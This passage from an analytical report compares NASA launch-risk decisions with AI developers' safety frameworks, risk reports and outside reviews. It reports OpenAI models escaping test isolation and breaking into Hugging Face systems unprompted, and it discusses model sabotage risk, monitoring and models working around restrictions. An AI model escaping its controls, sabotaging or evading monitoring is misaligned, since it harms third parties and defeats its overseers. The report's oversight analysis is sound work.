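One of Griffin's arguments was weak. He doubted the "probable" rating because the ramps had not caused a disaster in 114 flights, which is close to the reasoning that Feynman had criticised. That record is compatible with a risk of up to 2.6 per cent per flight, or up to about a one in three chance of losing a shuttle over the 16 flights then remaining. The case for launching rested mainly on the fallback plan, which O'Connor and Scolese accepted. In a statement that NASA released two days later, they said they expected the crew to return safely but still wanted a redesign before the flight.

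Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. The process was much better than in 1986, though the outcome alone doesn't show that Griffin was right. He had the objections in writing and answered them in public, and the plan allowed for the objectors being right. It is less clear how safe other engineers felt speaking up. Days before the launch, Charlie Camarda, the head of engineering at the Johnson Space Center, told colleagues that he was leaving the post against his will. He gave no specific reason, and NASA would not comment.

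### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced a comparable choice, without a fallback, over Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972. FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?* recounts that on the uncrewed Artemis I mission in late 2022, charred material broke off the Orion capsule's heat shield in chunks instead of wearing away gradually. In December 2024, NASA announced that gas had formed inside the hot material as Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose and dipped again. The gas could not escape and cracked the material.

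The capsule for Artemis II already had a shield of the same design, and replacing it would have meant a long delay. NASA kept the shield and changed the re-entry. Cutting the planned distance from entry to splashdown from 2,300 nautical miles to about 1,700 shortened the time in the damaging conditions, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026). An independent panel agreed with NASA about the cause. Camarda, by then retired, did not think NASA understood the cracking well enough to predict it. In January 2026 Jared Isaacman, the new administrator, invited him and other critics to go through the data with NASA's engineers, but Camarda remained opposed.

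The four astronauts had no station to wait on and no rescue craft, so the shield had to work. In that respect the decision was harder to defend than Griffin's. It was easier to defend than the O-ring decisions, because NASA had found a cause, reproduced it on the ground and changed the flight to account for it, whereas the booster managers had mostly changed what they counted as acceptable.

The crew splashed down safely on 10 April 2026, after the part of the mission that *‘It’s 13 minutes of things that have to go right’* (Gioino, 2026) called the most dangerous. NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost little char and had behaved as the ground tests suggested. One safe return is weak evidence about the risk, as the shuttle's history shows. A match between prediction and measurement is better evidence because it supports the explanation NASA had relied on.

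### Starliner

The reforms had already failed in part on another spacecraft. Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024 on a test flight planned to last about eight days. Managers knew before launch that the capsule was leaking helium, and engineers had not fully explained thruster failures on an earlier uncrewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach to the station, and the crew briefly could not fully control the capsule.

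The later decision about how to bring the crew home went better. Boeing argued that Starliner was safe enough, but NASA's engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave. In August NASA chose to send the capsule back empty. It landed without serious trouble, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after about nine months in space. NASA could be cautious because it had another way to bring them home, and this time it treated the missing evidence as a reason not to take the risk.

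NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and belatedly classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators found gaps in testing and faulty hardware, but also poor leadership and a breakdown of trust between the teams. NASA's wish for a second company able to carry astronauts had influenced technical decisions. Isaacman considered the poor decision-making more troubling than the faulty thrusters. By 2024 NASA had had technical authorities and a formal route for dissent for well over a decade, but these did not stop managers from launching a crew with thruster problems that nobody had fully explained.

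## When do AI developers' policies allow weaker safeguards because of competitors?

If a rival already offers the public a dangerous model without safeguards, an AI developer can argue that a second unguarded model may add little to the danger. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier safety frameworks both include rules for using this argument. NASA's managers could not defend a leaking joint by saying that another rocket leaked more, because their own crew was going to fly on theirs.

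Whether competitors' actions can justify weaker safeguards depends on whether one measures a model's absolute risk (the total it poses, whatever other developers do) or its marginal risk (what it adds to the risk from other available systems).

### Five developers and two kinds of danger

Suppose five developers each offer a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The chance of an attack is 2 per cent a year if at least one model lacks safeguards, and 0.1 per cent if all five have good ones. The chance is the same whether one model or all five lack safeguards, because a misuser needs only one unguarded model.

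| The other four models | Risk if the fifth has safeguards | Risk if the fifth has none | Marginal risk of leaving the fifth unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is unguarded | 2% | 2% | None |
| All have safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 points |

If none of the five developers has safeguards yet, each can truthfully claim that adding them alone would change nothing. Yet together they keep the risk 1.9 percentage points higher than it would be if all five had safeguards. A developer's marginal risk depends heavily on what the others do. Once four have installed safeguards, the fifth is responsible for the full 1.9 points, although its model has not changed. In practice the marginal risk would rarely be zero, since a new model might be cheaper or more capable than the ones misusers already have.

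Now suppose the danger is that a model acts on its own, for instance by breaking out of a test environment and attacking other computers. Each of five developers' models has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the fifth power, or 95.1 per cent, so the combined risk is about 4.9 per cent. With only four developers it would be about 3.9 per cent. Because one company's accident doesn't replace another's, the fifth developer adds 0.96 of a percentage point, almost its entire absolute risk of 1 per cent.

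The marginal argument fails here even if the rivals are reckless. Suppose the other four each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which gives a combined risk of 34.39 per cent. A fifth developer with a 1 per cent risk raises the total to 35.05 per cent. That increase of 0.66 percentage points is small relative to the total, but it is still about two-thirds of the risk the fifth developer would pose if it had no rivals.

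Many real threats resemble one case more than the other. Someone who wants help with a weapon, or who wants to steal a powerful model, needs only one poorly protected developer, which fits the first case. A model that misbehaves without anybody's instruction fits the second. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes such an incident from 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. The incident would have been just as harmful if another developer had also been careless in its testing.

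### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards during development too.

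The clause on competitors covers the possibility that another developer builds or releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

1. It must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
2. It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
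4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim.

The third condition works well in the second numerical case. If weaker safeguards raised OpenAI's own chance of an accident from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the combined risk would rise by nearly 0.9 percentage points, which is hard to dismiss. But the condition doesn't prevent weaker safeguards in the first case, where the misuser already has an unguarded model. The fourth condition doesn't help much there either, because the misuser will choose the rival's model. The clause would therefore allow all five developers to stay in the bad outcome, as long as each could point to another that was slightly worse.

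OpenAI's framework also has no special rule on who must approve an adjustment. Under its ordinary procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept residual risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. The framework sets no end date for an adjustment and does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

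Competitors can also affect a decision less visibly. When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The four conditions don't apply to this judgment, and the group could give a rival's model some weight without anyone announcing an adjustment. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so an outsider might still learn that a rival's model had influenced the outcome.

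OpenAI's framework limits this drift by measuring biological and chemical capability against the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were updated as new models came out, each dangerous model would make the next one look less dangerous. With a fixed baseline, a rival's new model can't lower a High rating, though it can change what OpenAI does about that rating.

### Has OpenAI used the clause?

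OpenAI has apparently not used the provision in its Preparedness Framework that allows weaker safeguards because of competitors. Using it properly would require a public acknowledgement, and OpenAI's main safety announcements of 2026 contain none. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations, which described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

Since then, OpenAI's most important decisions have been to slow development rather than weaken safeguards. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described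 a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI only partly halted Astra's development, since some training continued under the new controls. At that point it had not yet formally rated the model as Critical, which it did on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

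In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it announced the revision only in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The timing is awkward because OpenAI already has a model that the strictest of its existing standards were meant for. The new rules could keep the clause, tighten it or drop it.

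### Anthropic's change of policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

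The main text of Anthropic's October 2024 policy tied training and deployment to adequate safeguards. However, a footnote allowed the company to consider lowering its requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, effective 8 July) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

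Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including filters, vetted access and rewards for people who find weaknesses | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
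| Replacing the company's AI researchers, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test the models' behaviour, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states, and malicious insiders, gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

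In the first row, the plan and the recommendation are fairly close, and Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation. The gap is widest in the second row, where the possible harm is greatest. There the plan lists activities, while the recommendation describes a result, so Anthropic could complete every activity and still be unable to argue that the model was safe. Similarly, the infusion pump company could promise to run its test bench and publish the results without promising to hold back an update that failed.

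Anthropic's change lowers the standard itself instead of allowing an exception to it. The company made the change openly, and its policy lets the board approve such changes. But a model that falls short of the industry recommendations no longer needs a waiver, because the recommendations don't bind Anthropic. A critic could reasonably see this as a greater loosening than OpenAI's clause, which keeps the original requirement in place until somebody makes the case for an adjustment. A defender could reply that a modest promise the company will keep is better than a stricter one nobody expects it to keep under pressure.

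### Extra rules for arguments from marginal risk

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy also requires the company to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own marginal contribution is small. This prevents one of the easier abuses, reporting only the marginal risk.

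If the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also describe any benefits of keeping existing models in use or building more capable ones, and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

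The last requirement follows from the first numerical case, though it may look like an invitation to self-promotion. No single developer can remove the 1.9 points of avoidable risk, so a company that truthfully says it can't do so alone should be working for a rule that covers every developer. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems. In the numerical case, no company can avoid the other systems' risk by itself, but all five could avoid it by acting together.

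The approval rules also change if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. The US military similarly sends High risks to a more senior official, but Anthropic's requirement depends on the type of argument rather than the size of the risk.

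The stricter procedure is a useful check because it gives a say to people who aren't responsible for the next release. But the policy doesn't define a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people who would lose the final say may decide whether the stricter procedure applies. However, the board and the trust receive every report and could object. At least 200 employees also see the full text, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

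The policy is also weak on timing. The special approval applies to risk reports, which don't accompany every new model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between two reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't make clear whether the board and the trust must approve this analysis when it relies on marginal risk. MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, requires the appropriate authority to accept a risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it.

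### Three promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 contains some commitments to delay, but they depend on what other developers do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold in the second row of the table above.

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it still has a significant lead |
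| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

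None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A developer would feel the most pressure to cut corners in that situation, and Anthropic has not committed to delaying in it. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, and it states in version 3.4 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. Neither statement commits the company to pausing, so outsiders have nothing to hold it to.

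Anthropic's policy also sets a different burden of proof from OpenAI's clause. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before weakening its own safeguards. Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about its rivals before its first two promises to delay apply, and it expects that it often won't have enough information. If nobody knows how careful a competitor is, OpenAI's rule favours keeping the safeguards, while Anthropic's leaves the decision to the company's judgment. The engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch faced a similar problem because they had the burden of proof.

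The second scenario makes sense for misuse. One unguarded model is enough to undo everyone else's precautions, so it matters whether every competitor has taken them. The scenario makes less sense for a model that might sabotage its makers' work, because a careless rival doesn't make Anthropic's own model safer. The threshold for "highly capable" models involves both dangers, but the promise is the same for both.

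### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind also takes competitors into account. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic drew a similar distinction a year later. Google DeepMind's warning is looser than OpenAI's clause because it sets no conditions, such as making a public announcement or staying more careful than the least careful rival.

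Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, made marginal risk part of how Meta rates danger. It reserved the most serious rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a plain reading, a model can't uniquely enable something that another available model already makes possible, so a competitor's release could lower the rating of Meta's model before anyone discussed weaker safeguards. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence on its own criteria, but avoided much of this problem by using fixed baselines from the past.

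xAI relied more on test scores. Under its August 2025 framework, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. A limit like this doesn't depend on competitors, which makes it easy for an outsider to check. But it is only as good as the test, and a developer that found the limit inconvenient could rewrite it.

These companies revise their policies often, so the comparison holds only for the 2025 versions. It suggests checking for mentions of competitors in the definition of a dangerous model, the safeguards it requires, and the rules for changing them. Meta's approach is the hardest to notice because a model needs no exception if it doesn't receive the serious rating.

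### What is a promise worth if it yields to rivals?

OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival (Fortune, 2025). The basic complaint about such clauses is that competition is the main reason a developer would want to drop a safeguard. A promise with an exception for competition may therefore fail just when people need it.

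Critics also fear a ratchet, in which safeguards weaken and don't recover. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80 per cent. OpenAI could go down to 81 per cent if the other conditions are met, and a third developer with a similar clause could then follow. A company bound by such a clause must stay above the rival it cites, so standards can't fall below the least careful developer's. But that developer may get worse, or a still less careful one may enter the market. Nothing in the clause requires companies to raise their standards again afterwards. A review every 12 months, like the British one for aircraft cleared on limited evidence, would be a simple remedy.

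The defenders mainly argue that a lone pause lets the least careful company take the lead. In the first numerical case, they are largely right that pausing alone achieves nothing directly, because the risk stays at 2 per cent as long as another unguarded model is available. But this argument only applies to withdrawing a model, and a developer can usually keep selling a model with its safeguards on. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, which is a substantial burden but far smaller than that of giving up the race.

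In the second case a pause reduces risk directly, so the defenders need to show that it would make the other developers more dangerous. If all five developers have a 1 per cent risk and one drops out, the risk from each of the remaining four would have to rise to about 1.25 per cent to cancel the benefit. If the one that drops out has a 1 per cent risk but the other four are reckless, at 10 per cent each, a rise to about 10.23 per cent would be enough. A careful developer among reckless ones therefore needs only a little good influence, through its research or its example, to justify staying in.

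This is the strongest version of the defence, but it depends on how a company affects its rivals, which nobody has measured. A careful company may also make its rivals worse, because competition gives them a reason to hurry. Each developer may believe that it is the careful one. If all five do, all five stay in, and the combined risk remains at 4.9 per cent. Anthropic's policy requires it to describe the benefits of staying at the frontier when it relies on marginal risk, but not to estimate its effect on other developers. Even a rough estimate would give the board and the trust something to challenge.

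OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is some evidence that a developer will sometimes stop part of its work to fix its own problems, without waiting for its competitors. It is weaker evidence that one would hold back a finished model for months while a rival sold a similar one, because the pause in training lasted only two weeks and followed a serious security failure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

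Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so conditional promises achieve little without enforcement. The first numerical case may be more hopeful, because a developer that removes its safeguards when all the others have them raises the risk by 1.9 points for everybody, itself included. If it cares enough about that increase, it will keep its safeguards as long as it trusts the others to do the same. Promises like Anthropic's second one could then sustain an arrangement in which every developer keeps its safeguards, but they can't start one, because each company may wait for strong evidence about the others.

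Someone outside the companies could supply evidence about rivals' safeguards. Axios reports that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. OpenAI now wants developers to act jointly and governments to monitor and coordinate them. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. For now, a developer that wants to cite a careless rival as a reason for weaker safeguards has to judge that rival's safeguards largely from public evidence, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

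## What have AI developers recorded about the risks they accepted?

Before late 2025, AI developers published little about what they had given up to release a model sooner. Outsiders learned of several such trade-offs that year only because staff talked to journalists or somebody noticed a missing safety document.

### Shorter tests and missing documents

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the work, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to check a new model for dangers, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, which was about to be released, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

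Both accounts could be true. Automation can run a fixed set of tests in an afternoon, but it helps less with dangers that people find only after two months of trying things. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because, much as in the silent version of the infusion pump story, OpenAI published test results without stating how long it had first planned to test or who had agreed to a shorter period.

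Three releases that year came without a safety document or ahead of one.

| Model | Released | Safety document | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | A short model card about three weeks later, then a fuller one in late April | The first release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | A model card dated 20 August | An adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results |

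Google and OpenAI each treated a model as something less than a full frontier release, which meant that it needed no safety report and nobody had to sign off on omitting one. OpenAI had some grounds for this, since GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3, which came out two days later with a system card. Google's position is harder to accept because the public could use its "experimental" model within days. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

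Practice has improved since then. OpenAI opened a public page of safety test results in May 2025, xAI began to publish model cards, and the law now requires some developers to publish such documents. But a model card mostly describes tests and safeguards, and it doesn't have to record that anyone weighed the remaining risk and decided to accept it.

### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic came closer to such a record on 28 October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's Claude models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The report names its four authors, and two other employees signed an internal review.

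METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave an outside opinion on Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic (2025) had removed passages that might help misusers or reveal trade secrets, and it asked METR whether the cuts were appropriate. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without the redactions, so somebody outside the company has seen the passages that readers can't see.

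However, the report appeared only after customers had been using one of the models it assessed, Claude Opus 4, for five months. It covered the models as of summer 2025, and most of its evidence ended on 20 August. The US military requires somebody to accept a risk before exposure begins, so under its rule this acceptance would have come too late.

### February 2026: four ratings and one sentence

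Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first report required under the company's new policy. It covers four threats instead of one, and it covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use. Anthropic rated the same threats again in August, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) and others reported.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
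| A model sabotages or manipulates an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI automates research, which speeds up technology dangerously | Very low | Low |
| Individuals or small groups use a model to obtain known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later corrected to low) | Low |
| Better-resourced groups create new weapons of this kind | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

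For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do, which safeguards exist and what risk remains. It gives both the marginal risk and the absolute risk. It defines absolute risk here as the level the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices, so a company can't make this risk look small by counting only its own share.

Anthropic's case for the benefits takes four pages. The company argues that staying at the frontier lets it favour especially beneficial uses of AI, make safety practices practical enough for others to adopt, and inform the world about the technology. In the summary, Anthropic determines in one sentence that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. The full version of this determination takes up part of a page,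 while the analysis of sabotage runs to about 45 pages.

A short determination would be enough if the risks were clearly tiny and the benefits clearly large. But the benefits Anthropic cites come from its existence as a leading company, not from any particular release, so the same sentence could justify releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February, in May or to half as many customers. When Michael Griffin overruled NASA's safety chief about the shuttle's foam, he explained how waiting would affect the remaining flights. Anthropic's summary doesn't explain what waiting would do.

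### A survey of 16 people

METR reviewed two parts of the February evidence. The first was Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a separate document that covers only Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the version dated 11 February, a few days after the model's release. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

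The second review, of the section on automated research, was much harsher. Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research in key fields, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff in which it counted one missing reply as a "no". In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys.

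Sixteen people can't establish much. By the rule of thumb used for the missile switches, even if 16 randomly chosen staff all gave the same answer, nearly a fifth of the whole staff could still disagree. The argument also had a gap, because AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced every researcher.

METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that emerged after the release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic was apparently right about the risk but had not shown that it was. In the pump case, this would be like shipping on Friday based on a few engineers' opinions and then passing the test on Monday.

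### April 2026: very low, but higher

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, assesses the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the company offered only to selected customers. It rates the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and had improved its monitoring, but the model was also better at working around restrictions and worked more independently.

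Anthropic separately estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security. The risk depends on both, so a better-behaved model can be more dangerous. If attempts became half as likely but three times as likely to succeed, the risk would rise by half.

The update also records errors that Anthropic had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic judged that these errors posed no significant risk with this model, but that the same standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models". That month it froze changes to its production training environments for about four weeks, during which it found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

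An admission like this is useful because it gives later readers something to check. The rating is less useful, because "higher" could mean a tenth higher or ten times higher and the rating would still be "very low".

### August 2026: why misalignment rose to low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) came out on the 14th and covers the period up to 15 July. It includes an unreleased model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Its misalignment section sets out eight claims, which makes the reasoning easier to challenge than the February report's.

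Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment limited to particular ones. For each, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm would follow and what share of that harm its safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm. To use invented figures, if there is a 5 per cent chance of a hidden problem, a 10 per cent chance that it leads to an attempt at catastrophe and a 20 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000.

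In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the ratings have no strict definition, which leaves the conclusion partly a matter of impression. Somebody could reasonably call a probability of 1 in 1,000 "very low", but in the US military's matrix, a catastrophic hazard with that probability lies on the line between Serious and High.

Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a risk rating of very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it chose "low" because recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. The higher rating added a margin for error. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had little choice, since its eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than one of its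 parts.

He would lean towards "medium", partly because the argument depends on a list of eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe, and ruling those out is weak evidence about unexpected dangers.

Senior people at Anthropic also disagreed about the new rating, according to a Claude model that reviewed the draft with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model described the decision as "genuinely contested". It also said one section was more reassuring than the evidence allowed, and objected that Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not take the time to address them in more detail.

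Publishing criticism of one's own document is commendable, but the review took 24 minutes, and a developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer. At NASA, Bryan O'Connor and Chris Scolese wrote signed objections on the flight certificate. Nobody outside Anthropic knows who thought the risk was higher, or why.

One clear improvement is that Anthropic now reviews the risk of models it uses only internally before staff start using them. At first, it let staff use Model 2 only where controls were better. Mowshowitz notes that the review is much shorter than one for a public release and consists mostly of discussion among the main people involved. But unlike the pilot, it still puts a decision before the exposure.

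### Two rewritten thresholds

The August report also explains changes to the thresholds that trigger stronger protections. The threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people concerned, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic judges that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

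This is a lowered standard, like the pump company's 40-hour rule. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to treat the threshold as crossed, or at least explain why it wasn't. The new wording may well describe the danger better, because many tools help an expert a little. But Anthropic made the change when its models were near the threshold, and Mowshowitz argues that developers should make it much harder to relax a rule when it is about to apply.

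The other threshold, for AI research, is now reached when automation doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic regards this as an early warning rather than the catastrophe itself. The company believes AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On a test built from problems its staff had already solved, Model 2 found the underlying cause 62.8 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

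### Did anyone outside review the August report?

Nobody outside Anthropic had formally reviewed the report when it came out. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not. METR reviewed two of the report's sections that autumn.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, as relatively lightweight. They used only the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

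METR's second review covered automated research, and METR had far more access for it, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. For this review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

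The disagreement matters more than the shared rating of "low". An early warning is meant to prompt a company to prepare while the risk is still small, so missing one loses preparation time even if nothing goes wrong. In this case, the warning may have come in July and the outside opinion in November.

METR's independence is disputed. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Its reviews have been more critical than this might suggest, especially the one in May. But Gyges is right about METR's authority, since the model stayed on sale after METR called the evidence for a rating inadequate.

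### The filters that nobody knew were off

All these ratings concern risks that somebody had noticed. The August report also describes one that Anthropic had overlooked. Since May 2025 the company had used automatic filters to stop its more capable models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Those filters did not run until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors help train models by chatting with them and rating their answers.

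About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges over the eleven months. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of suspicious conversations, so those conversations raised no alerts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers the filters are meant to stop.

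After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

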